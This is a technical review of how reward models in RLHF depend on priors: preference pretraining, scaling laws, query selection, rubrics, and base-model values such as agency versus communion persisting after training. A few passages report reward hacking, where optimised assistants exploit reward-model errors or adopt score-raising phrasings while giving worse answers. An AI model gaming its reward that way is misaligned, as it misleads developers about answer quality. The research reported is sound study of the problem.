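A new user of an assistant may answer five questions, but the company that trains it can pay for hundreds of thousands of comparisons, which it usually pools to fit one reward model for everybody. Priors might matter less with this much data, as they did for gambles, where a theory-based prior added almost nothing after 10,000 problems. This is harder to check for text because practically every reward model starts as a pretrained language model, which is itself a prior. Most experiments therefore measure what further assumptions or data add to that prior.

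### Two priors in one pipeline

To make a reward model, developers usually take a language model and remove the last layer, which predicts the next word. They replace it with a layer that turns the model's internal summary of a prompt and answer into a single number, then train the network on comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula. The new layer starts with random weights, but the rest of the network has already learned to represent features like topic, tone and whether one sentence follows from another. The comparisons mostly have to determine how much these features affect the score, which takes far less feedback than learning the features from scratch. The starting weights can also pass on values from the base model, including unwanted ones.

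The benefit of a given amount of feedback depends heavily on the starting model. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter language models to judge pairs of answers, using 5,000 comparisons for each. Tulu3-8B-SFT's average score on four benchmarks rose from 45.3% to 55.0%, while Qwen3-8B's went from 75.0% to 74.7%. Guessing earns less than 50% on some of these benchmarks. Qwen3-8B's earlier training had apparently covered most of what these comparisons could teach.

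The final stage of the pipeline has a prior of its own. As Li and Yan set it out, developers adjust the language model to maximise

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, to give its full name) measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. In InstructGPT, the best value of β was about 0.01 to 0.02. The solution to this problem is

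P_new(answer) ∝ P_start(answer) × exp(reward / β)

Reinforcement learning with a limit on divergence from the starting model has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. An answer that the starting model would hardly ever give needs a much higher reward than other answers to become likely. The limit therefore reduces both the harm from a wrong reward model and the benefit from an accurate one.

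### Pretraining on public votes

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) tried to improve the reward model's prior with freely available human judgments. They added a stage called preference model pretraining between pretraining on text and training on paid comparisons. They assembled 5.8 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, counting the answer with more votes as the better one, and 1.1 million pairs of comments from Reddit. Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia, each made up of a page before and after an editor had undone suspected vandalism.

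They then fine-tuned the models on seven smaller tasks, such as picking the better of two summaries, the most sensible continuation of a story or the acceptable action. With 500 comparisons for fine-tuning, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters, but not for smaller ones. With 5,000, the large models still improved, but by less.

The form of the pretraining also mattered. Askell and colleagues pretrained some models to rank the better answer in each pair above the worse one, and others to label each answer separately as good or bad. After 500 fine-tuning comparisons, the models pretrained on labels were on average 5 percentage points more accurate than those pretrained on rankings, and after 5,000 they were still 2 points ahead.

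This surprised some of the researchers, since a ranking contains more information. Their explanation is that models must partly unlearn a detailed ranking when the new task ranks things differently. They tested this on 676 meaningless symbols with a secret order. Some models first learned a version of the order scrambled by 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, then learned the true order from comparisons. The more swaps, the more comparisons the models needed, and past a certain point they did worse than a model with no pretraining. Models that had learned only which half of the order each symbol belonged to did about as well as those pretrained on a moderately scrambled order. This coarser pretraining works like the wide prior in the train example.

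Another of their experiments reproduced the crossing curves of a misplaced prior. When the extra stage only taught the model to pick the winner of each pair, the model did better than one that had skipped the stage when both were fine-tuned on few comparisons, but worse when they were fine-tuned on more. Askell and colleagues suspect that such a model learns shortcuts, for instance favoring longer texts. The problem disappeared when they also trained the model to predict the text of the better answer, word by word.

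Anthropic adopted the method, and all the preference models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) went through the extra stage. That stage used a tenth of the learning rate for pretraining on text, and the final training on human feedback used a hundredth. Small steps keep the weights near the prior, as with the network that started from a theory of gambling.

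### The head start after 800,000 comparisons

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, repeated the idea on a larger scale and tested whether the benefit lasts as the number of comparisons grows. They trained language models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from StackExchange. They then fine-tuned these models, and copies not trained on the StackExchange pairs, on three existing sets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. The table gives the largest model's accuracy in per cent, averaging the published results where a row covers several tests.

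| Tests | 7,000, without votes | 7,000, with votes | 100,000, without | 100,000, with | 800,000, without | 800,000, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a right answer (8 tests) | 69.7 | 74.9 | 72.2 | 75.5 | 78.1 | 79.0 |
| Choices by users of a chatbot site (1 test) | 64.8 | 66.7 | 65.1 | 66.9 | 68.1 | 68.9 |
| Answers with planted flaws (3 tests) | 83.0 | 86.4 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 85.9 | 85.5 |
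| Safety (4 tests) | 89.2 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 89.6 | 87.0 | 86.6 |

In the first two rows, 7,000 comparisons on top of the votes gave better results than 100,000 comparisons without them. But the columns don't form a proper learning curve, because the three sets differ in their questions and in how the labels were made, and GPT-4 rather than people scored the answers in the middle set. We therefore can't conclude that the votes were equivalent to more than 93,000 comparisons. The decline in the gain is easier to trust. On questions with a right answer, the gain fell from 5.2 points to 3.3 and then 0.8.

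In the last two rows, the votes improved results only with the smallest set and slightly worsened them with the others. This may be noise, because the 7-billion-parameter model still improved on both kinds of test with 800,000 comparisons.

The choice of forum made a large difference. With 800,000 pairs from each forum, a model scored 84.4% on the RewardBench benchmark when trained on StackExchange, 77.0% when trained on Reddit, and 69.0% when trained on Quora. A model trained only on votes from StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3%, so a prior learned from judgments of mathematical answers transferred well to judgments of quite different answers.

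### Tests of taste

Wang and colleagues also tested the models during training on votes, before any fine-tuning. On tests with planted flaws, models of every size kept improving as the number of votes grew. On mathematics, programming and factual knowledge, the largest model improved steadily, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did not improve. But on three tests of taste, labelled by users of a chatbot site, trained annotators and GPT-4, the loss soon levelled off or rose at every model size.

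They trace part of this to style. Early in training, a model correctly picked the winner in 82% of pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second slowly rose, so the model was gradually losing a crude preference for length. Some of the judges in the tests of taste still had that preference.

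Wang and colleagues tested the effect on an assistant by generating 256 answers to each question and having the largest reward model pick one. On the benchmark Arena Hard, which instructs its AI judge to value concise answers, the picks improved until the model had seen 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose judge only has to choose the better answer, they were best after 600,000. So the extra votes made the model better at predicting what StackExchange voters like, but at some point this began to diverge from what AlpacaEval's judge chooses. More data had the same effect as a narrower prior around the wrong centre. Style doesn't fully explain this, because more votes still didn't help on the tests of taste after a statistical correction for length and formatting.

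### The square root of a logarithm

The quality of an assistant depends on both the accuracy of its reward model and how hard developers optimise against that model. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, and optimised against the smaller models. The true reward, as measured by the large model, first rose with the square root of the divergence between the optimised and initial policies, then fell as the optimisation began to exploit the smaller model's errors. They also varied the number of comparisons but found no simple law for its effect.

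Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

achievable gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, K is the permitted divergence from the starting model, and logarithms are natural. K is easiest to picture with best-of-N sampling, in which the system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. The divergence is then log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 3.6 for 100.

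The law follows from two limits on what a learner can achieve. In this model, the true rewards of a very large pool of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers suitable. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the learner has no information about the rest, so their expected reward is the average. The learner can at best identify the highest-reward answer among the roughly 2pM suitable ones in the comparisons. The tail of a normal distribution thins so quickly that the highest of m draws is only about σ√(2 log m) above the average.

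The other limit comes from the divergence. A budget of K is roughly enough to take the best of e^K answers from the starting model, and by the same rule this best answer lies about σ√(2K) above the average. Whichever limit is lower applies:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Aouad and colleagues construct a scheme that comes close to this ceiling. It compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which uses all M comparisons and yields a complete ranking. For each prompt, it then draws up to e^K suitable answers from the ranked ones and picks the highest-ranked one. For large M and K, the ceiling is at most √2 times what this scheme achieves. Noisy judgments lower the gain but don't change the form of the law.

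If 1% of answers suit any given prompt, the ceiling rises as follows:

| Comparisons | Highest possible gain, in standard deviations | Divergence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.26 | 2.6 |
| 6,000 | 3.10 | 4.8 |
| 60,000 | 3.77 | 7.1 |
| 600,000 | 4.33 | 9.4 |
| 6,000,000 | 4.84 | 11.7 |

The first 5,400 extra comparisons raise the ceiling by 0.83, and the last 5.4 million raise it by 0.50. Developers can also use the right-hand column to set K. Ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more units of divergence. A smaller K than this wastes some of the feedback, and a larger one risks the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

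In their test, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of the larger model's choices, and used the smaller models for best-of-N sampling with up to 8,192 answers. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, and about 95% to 96% when they made the judge so unreliable that a third of its choices changed.

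The experiment leaves little doubt that growth is slow. For the smallest reward model, a curve proportional to the square root of M explained only 80% of the variation, and a straight line 57%. It is less clear that growth follows the proposed law, the square root of the logarithm of M. For the same model, a plain logarithm explained 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2% for the proposed law, and with noisy choices the plain logarithm fit slightly better. The evidence for the proposed law is stronger for the two larger models. The researchers also needed the true reward to measure the peak and know where to stop optimising. A developer who has only the learned reward would probably stop too early or too late and gain less.

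### What the law leaves out

The derivation treats the rewards of different answers as independent, which is perhaps the least structured assumption possible. A comparison between two answers therefore gives no information about a third, even one that differs from the winner by a single comma. If rewards are instead linear, as the d/n rule assumes, a learner that has found the weights can compute the reward of every answer, including answers that nobody has compared.

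The assumption cannot explain the experiment that supports the law. None of the 128 test prompts appeared in the training data, and the system generated new answers to them. A learner that treated answers as unrelated would not have improved on these, but the reward models did, so they must have generalized from other prompts, presumably with the help of their pretraining.

In the theory, a comparison carries over to other prompts only through p, the fraction of answers that suit a prompt. Because the ceiling depends on p and M only through their product, a prior that made every comparison relevant to ten times as many prompts would raise the ceiling as much as collecting ten times as many comparisons. A good prior would then multiply the effective amount of feedback, like the pretraining in the study by Hernandez and colleagues. But Aouad and colleagues did not compare priors, since all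 their reward models started from pretrained weights, so it is unknown whether a different start would shift the curve sideways, make it steeper or do neither.

### A tenfold saving from the same start

The ceiling also assumes that someone chooses all the comparisons in advance, without any knowledge of the rewards. A learner that uses early answers to decide what to ask next may do better. At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested this with a language model of 9 billion parameters and four ways of running RLHF:

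- **Offline.** The starting model writes both answers in every comparison. Training begins after all the choices are in.
- **Periodic.** After about every 25,600 choices, the researchers retrain the reward model and the language model from scratch, and the new language model writes the next answers.
- **Online.** Both models change a little after every 64 choices.
- **Information-directed.** This works like the online version, but an estimate of uncertainty determines which answers to compare.

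With fewer than 20,000 choices, the last method matched what the offline method achieved with 200,000. The measure was how often a simulated judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

All four methods began with the same pretrained weights, had roughly the same number of parameters and used the Bradley–Terry formula. None had more information about what people want, so the tenfold saving doesn't come from better assumptions about preferences. Part of it comes from online updating, which by itself did much better than the offline method. As the language model improves, it stops writing its old answers, so comparisons between them become less useful. An online learner compares answers that the current model might give.

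Online training adjusts the language model using the estimated probability that an answer beats the one it is compared with, minus one half. With this signal alone, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the model also avoided the collapse, but with worse results. Online training also needed a separate reward model to work well, since the best version without one only slightly improved on offline training.

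The rest of the saving comes from query selection. The information-directed method attaches 100 small networks to the reward model, each made of a trained part and a fixed random part. Where feedback is scarce, the random parts make the networks' predictions differ. The language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the method selects for feedback the pair whose winner the networks disagree on most. For example, when asked to label the sentiment of a remark about drinking water, the model wrote both "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A choice between these would provide almost no information. The method instead selected "positive" and "Neutral". The random parts are a prior in the technical sense, but they favour no particular preferences.

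This result is hard to reconcile with *Random Is Hard to Beat*, where query selection helped little or not at all. That study used no separate reward model, which may partly explain the difference. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) also recommends choosing pairs for their expected information when the budget is tight, and likewise leaves the Bradley–Terry formula unchanged.

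The DeepMind experiments used a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. It was trained on real human feedback, but unlike a group of annotators, it had one consistent set of preferences, and its choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. It also scored the final models, so anything those models learned about its quirks counted as progress.

Asghari and colleagues also mention a thousandfold saving, which is an extrapolation. They fitted the formula

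win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to each method's results, where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. On the extended curves, a million choices with the best method match a billion with the offline one. The offline experiment stopped at 200,000 choices, so its curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data, and another formula that fits the measured range equally well could give a very different factor.

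### More prompts for the same reward model

Developers can also add data in the final stage by giving the language model more prompts to practise on. This adds no human judgments and makes the result depend more on the reward model's accuracy. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu et al., 2025), researchers at ByteDance added 5 million prompts to an existing 1 million and saw no improvement. Performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

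The reward model compared each new answer with a reference answer and gave a score above 0.5 if it rated the new answer higher. Answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many with high scores were worse than the reference and had just picked up phrasings that raised the score. This was more common among answers with higher scores.

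They then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of new prompts, which helped. Keeping 20% or 50% made the results worse. They also moved programming and mathematics to the start of training. With both changes, the larger of their two models scored 67.6 instead of 64.4 in human evaluation.

The type of reward affected how long training kept improving performance. When a program could check the answer, for instance by running the code, performance improved throughout. It improved for about 2,800 steps with a reward model that was given a correct answer for reference, and for about 2,100 with reward models that weren't. A checking program needs no comparisons, because its designers specify the reward completely. This is the extreme case of a structured prior, and it works only for tasks where somebody can define success. For matters of taste, the reward still has to come from feedback, and Asghari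 and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which much more preference data brought insignificant gains.

### Naming the attributes

Comparisons provide little information partly because they leave out the reasons for the choice. If the preferred answer is longer, more polite and more accurate than the other, any of these differences could explain the label. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes this objection to Bradley–Terry reward models, which have to infer what mattered from patterns across many comparisons. A rubric, or list of named attributes, could remove some of that work, because the model would only have to learn their weights.

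Current systems more often write the rubric in plain language and give it to a language model that acts as the judge. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, derived theirs from 70 comparisons. For each comparison, a language model proposes criteria that might explain the choice, checks whether they lead to the right verdict and revises them if they don't. An algorithm then selects a varied set of about 60 of these criteria, and the system groups them under five headings.

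With this rubric, Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on the benchmark RewardBench2. A reward model built on the same language model and trained on 26 million comparisons scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues describe this as a roughly 370,000-fold reduction in data, but most of that reduction is due to the judge, Qwen3-8B, which already scored about 74% without the rubric or any comparisons. The 70 comparisons added 6.5 points to a prior that was nearly as good as the trained reward model. They can't have supplied much of the rubric's content, because 70 choices contain at most 70 bits of information, which is less than it takes to write down one sentence. They mainly helped select criteria that the language model could already formulate.

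Changing the test procedure can also shift scores by more than the 2.7-point lead. On the same benchmark, Kawabata and Sugawara measured 69.7% for Qwen3-8B without a rubric, nearly 5 points less than the other study did.

Kawabata and Sugawara provide a fairer test, since they held the amount of data fixed. They first trained judges without rubrics on 5,000 comparisons. Then they gave these judges rubrics that the underlying language models had written, each with an explanation and a list of yes-or-no questions. GPT-5 sorted the rubrics into good and poor ones. These are the percentages of correct verdicts on 300 difficult pairs, in which the worse answer has the more attractive style:

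| Rubric | Tulu3-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Picked at random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Good | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Poor | 39.6 | 49.3 |

A good rubric added 8 to 14 points and a poor one took away 11 or 12, so a rubric used as a prior can do about as much harm as good. An average one makes little difference. The gain from good rubrics is probably overstated, because one of GPT-5's criteria for a good rubric was how well it separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. Rubrics can't be selected this way for a pair that has no label yet.

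The paper's method, C2, is designed to keep the benefit of helpful rubrics while avoiding the harm of misleading ones. For each training comparison, a language model writes 16 rubrics, and the system records whether each one pushes the judge towards or away from the right verdict. One model then learns to write helpful rubrics, while the judge learns to recognise misleading ones and decide without them. Averaged over the four benchmarks, this raised accuracy from 55.0% to 58.3% for Tulu3 and from 74.7% to 78.5% for Qwen3, with practically the same comparisons. Language models trained with these judges also had higher win rates on AlpacaEval, adjusted for answer length, rising from 19.0% to 25.0% and from 38.2% to 40.9% respectively.

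These gains of three to four points are the clearest evidence here that structure helps a reward model at a fixed amount of feedback. Some of the improvement may come from extra training, since the method turns each comparison into several exercises. Because Kawabata and Sugawara trained at only one sample size, their results can't show how many comparisons the structure replaces or whether its advantage would remain with 100,000 comparisons.

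Rubrics from a model four times as large raised the Tulu3 judge from 55.0% to 70.4%, but the Qwen3 judge only from 74.7% to 78.4%, no more than its own trained rubrics had achieved. The weaker judge gained more from the larger model's rubrics, just as it had from the 5,000 comparisons.

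## Reward models that keep the values of their base model

Starting a reward model from a pretrained language model greatly reduces the feedback it needs, but the pretrained weights also bias it towards certain values. This bias should fade as comparisons accumulate, as the influence of the wrong centre does in the train example. Researchers can measure how long this takes by training two reward models on the same comparisons, starting from different language models. Any remaining difference between the two comes from the starting models or from chance.

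### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

A reward model can score any answer, so researchers can score every possible answer of a given length. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for one-token answers in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. Their main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for models built on Google's Gemma 2.

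The study covered ten of the best public reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. The choice of base model explained about a quarter of the variation in how much the reward models' token rankings differed. The same developer had trained one Gemma-based model and one Llama-based model on the same comparisons. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

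Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this was part of a pattern. They used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into agency words, which concern a person's own goals (such as "freedom", "success" and "ability"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love", "family" and "friendship"). The researchers wrote 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and calculated each category's median rank for each reward model.

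The prompts about the worst thing are an important control. A reward model might score "love" highly just because the word is common, and the 2025 paper found that reward models overrate common tokens. But a model that values communion should rank communion words higher as answers to prompts about the best thing and lower as answers to prompts about the worst.

The results passed this test. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. The group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks followed bell curves, a randomly drawn communion ranking from the Gemma group would be higher than one from the Llama group about 61% of the time.

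The highest-ranked words matter most because training an assistant with the reward model pushes the assistant towards them. On average, the top ten tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models. Llama-based models therefore favour agency only in comparison with Gemma-based ones.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. With prompts about the best thing, Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based models did, while Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed with prompts about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group ranked the words higher with both kinds of prompt, which is hard to interpret as a difference in values.

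The ten public models also differ in size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones have at most 8 billion, so comparing them cannot fully separate the effect of the base model from the effect of size.

### The difference before any reward training

If the values come from pretraining, they should be visible in the base models. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are similar in size, give to 82 nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked agency nouns higher, while Gemma favored communion nouns. The order again reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing. These differences appeared both in the versions with pretraining only and in the versions trained to follow instructions, from which developers usually build reward models.

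They then compared the two models across their whole shared vocabulary. For this they used the formula that links a model's probabilities before and after reinforcement learning, solved for the reward:

reward = β × log(P_new / P_old) + constant

The formula works for any two language models, even if neither was trained from the other. With Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

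The log ratio exaggerates differences between the models on answers that both are very unlikely to give. If Gemma gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a trillion and Llama one in a million, the log ratio is 13.8. A word whose probability rises from 5% to 50% between the models has a log ratio of only 2.3. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the meaningless token a score of 0.000007 and the word a score of 0.63. To check this measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience". The measure's ten highest-scoring words were those ten.

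In a comparison from Gemma to Llama on the prompt about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest of 85,517 scores, a formatting mark had the lowest, and "Love" had the second lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size. These results don't show which texts or training choices produced the difference.

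### The same comparisons on two base models

To measure how long the difference lasts, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They trained both on the same comparisons, with the same settings and the usual Bradley–Terry formula. They used the Skywork data set, which had about 77,000 comparisons, and samples of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback.

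During training on Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 steps and then persisted. The rankings of agency and communion words settled about a third of the way through, after roughly 51,000 comparisons (16 per step) and before the models had seen the whole data set once. The second pass through the data hardly changed the gap.

The words whose scores changed most show that the comparisons pulled the models towards each other. The Gemma-based model's score rose for "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "compromises" and fell for "accuracy" and "decision".

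The gap was smaller in finished models trained on more comparisons, and the source of the comparisons made little difference. Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more. The Skywork set, from the developers of several leading public reward models, has fewer.

This figure is roughly the amount of feedback after which the choice between these two priors makes little difference on this one contrast. It is not the data worth of either base model, because nobody measured how accurate the models were about agency and communion. The figure also depends on the training method. Christian and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, as Binz and colleagues did for Centaur, and training all the weights might have closed the gap sooner.

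The use of one-word answers also limits the experiment. At the end of training on Skywork, the highest-scoring answer of a model built on Alibaba's Qwen was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a word common in software licences. Averages over many words are more reliable than any single top-scoring word. The 2025 paper also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, but a high score for the word "freedom" may not predict how a model scores advice about whether to leave a marriage. The reward models in the controlled experiment were small. The gap between the base models grows with size, so larger reward models may need more comparisons.

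### Two gaps that did not close

The Qwen-based model favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the Llama-based model did not narrow during training on Skywork and may have widened. After training on 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback, the Qwen-based model still differed from both other models.

A widening gap does not fit the train example, where the same answers bring any two travellers' priors closer together. The gap may widen because the base model affects what a reward model learns from a comparison as well as where it starts. If two networks represent the same pair of answers differently, they may learn to reward different features from the same choice. The Qwen experiment was exploratory, though, and involved only one base model of 3 billion parameters.

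The other case involves far more feedback. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, designed a training method that preserves the base model's ability to write text. Instead of replacing the layer that predicts the next word, Yang and colleagues kept it alongside the reward layer and minimised

(1 − α) × error on comparisons + α × error on writing text

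The second term is the regulariser. In its most reliable form, it trains the network to predict the text of the preferred answer, which discourages changes that would damage what the network already knows. These are the percentages of comparisons that reward models built on an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma predicted correctly:

| Training | Comparisons | Same source as training | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
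|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base network frozen | 40,000 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Base network frozen | 400,000 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Ordinary | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| With regulariser | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| With regulariser | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

On the two tests from other sources, the regularised model, whose network was kept close to its starting point, did better with 40,000 comparisons than the ordinary model did with 400,000. But freezing the network completely left the model unable to benefit from extra data.

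The same protection may preserve the base model's values. Christian and colleagues found a striking gap between Gemma-based and Llama-based models that Yang and colleagues had trained first on more than 630,000 comparisons and then, in the ordinary way, on Skywork. These seem to be the same two models as in the original "Love" and "Freedom" example, so they aren't independent evidence for the pattern.

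The models that needed about 100,000 comparisons differ from these models in the regulariser, the mixture of comparisons and the stages of training, any of which could have kept the gap open. To separate the effects, someone would have to train both base models on the same 630,000 comparisons, with and without the regulariser. Until then, it remains possible that the method that saves the most feedback also makes unwanted values last longest.

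### Neither side is known to be right

The experiments show that the reward models disagree, but not whether people would choose "freedom" or "love", so they do not establish that these differences are errors. Both models could be wrong in the same direction, and training them until they agree would not reveal it. The comparisons moved the two models towards a point between them, but people who judge chatbot answers are rarely asked to weigh independence against friendship.

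An independent standard would have to come from people. The 2025 paper compared reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where volunteers compare concepts, people and things from Wikipedia, and found broad agreement. But those volunteers are not a representative sample. Elle reports in *Reward Model Perspectives* that reward models align poorly with several demographic groups on controversial topics. If groups differ in how they weigh agency and communion, a single reward model will be wrong about some of them, whichever base model it is built on.

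Other biases are more clearly errors. The 2025 paper found that reward models systematically gave low scores to words for groups such as Black people, Jews and gay people. It suggests that training against harmful answers may have caused this, since such words often appear in abusive text. If so, the feedback introduced the error, and more of the same feedback would not remove it.

### Honesty and kindness during training

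Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) at Harvard and Google DeepMind found a similar influence of the base model in assistants. Their paper, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used stories in which someone has to comment on a friend's work. For example, a friend bakes a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The language model chooses among eight replies, made from four adjectives and their negations. A reply such as "not amazing" is kinder than the plain truth but still informative.

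To infer what a language model values from these choices, Murthy and colleagues used a psychological model of polite speech:

utility = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

The last term measures how well a reply conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to appear to have. As in IRL, the weights are inferred from the choices, with a softmax linking utility to behaviour.

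Two base models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, were each trained on two sets of feedback with two algorithms, which made eight combinations. The value weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Feedback that emphasised harmlessness led to more weight on kindness than feedback that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions. But the assistants still differed by base model, with the Qwen-based ones keeping a higher weight on information and the Llama-based ones a higher weight on impression.

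The experiment may understate the influence of base models, because all the assistants first trained on the preferred answers from the feedback. In half of the combinations, the assistants also learned from ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 and one of the ten that Christian and colleagues examined. That training could have brought Llama's values into the Qwen-based assistants, in addition to any from Qwen's own weights.

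Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found the same kind of persistence in cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. They trained two base models on each other's instruction data and measured 32 biases. The models' bias patterns grouped more clearly by base model than by instruction data.

Two base models can both change a great deal under the same training and still end up with different values. *Where do LLM values come from* followed one open model, Olmo 3 7B, through each stage of training and ranked 265 values by how strongly the model's answers expressed them. The rankings changed most when the model learned to imitate example answers and when it trained directly on comparisons.

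### Comparisons that say little about values

So many comparisons may be needed partly because few of them concern values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined two popular sets of comparisons and found that the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions on subjects such as immigration. They differed mainly in length, tone and style. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison gives no information about an attribute on which both answers are equal. If only one comparison in a hundred involved a difference between agency and communion, just 1,000 out of 100,000 comparisons would bear on it.

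Bhatia and colleagues followed language models through training and found that the models' positions were largely set by imitating example answers and changed less by training on comparisons. They describe the later changes as minimal, although support on climate change rose by up to 27 percentage points with one algorithm. To test whether the comparisons were responsible, they wrote pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it.

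These pairs changed the models' positions, but the effect depended on the algorithm. Direct preference optimisation strongly reinforced positions a model already leaned towards, but moved it only partway towards the opposite ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model hardly changed the position on immigration in either direction. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this small effect to the limit on how far the model can diverge from the starting model, since a weaker limit allowed larger changes.

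### Correcting a reward model after training

Editing a finished reward model would avoid the cost of more comparisons. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried this on five public reward models, three of which shared a training procedure but had different base models. To remove a preference for length, for example, they average the network's internal summaries of long correct answers and subtract the average for short correct answers. This gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then remove that direction from the summary h of every new answer:

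corrected h = h − (p · h) × p

The correction reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers. It did not work well for flattery, or for a bias Fein and colleagues newly identified, in which reward models favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models. They also cite a finding that reward models rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher. They did not test agency and communion, so it is unknown whether one direction captures that difference.

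Removing one bias can also create another. Some newer reward models, trained on data selected to prevent a preference for long answers, now prefer short wrong answers to long correct ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure elsewhere. *BiasReducer* (2026) instead identifies several attributes that influence a reward model's scores and adjusts the model's final layer for each new data set. Across five reward models, one version improved results on three benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. However, the method targets superficial attributes such as length and confidence.

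Values are harder to correct because there is no agreed target. Most people would accept that a wrong answer should not beat a correct one because of length alone, but no comparable rule ranks "freedom" against "love". Christian and colleagues recommend paying attention to values during pretraining and when choosing a base model, and both require deciding which values to aim for. Developers can at least find out where they need to decide by training reward models from two or more base models on the same comparisons. Where the reward models give different rankings, the feedback has not settled the question, and developers can ask people about it directly.

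## Inverse reinforcement learning with a wrong model of human behaviour

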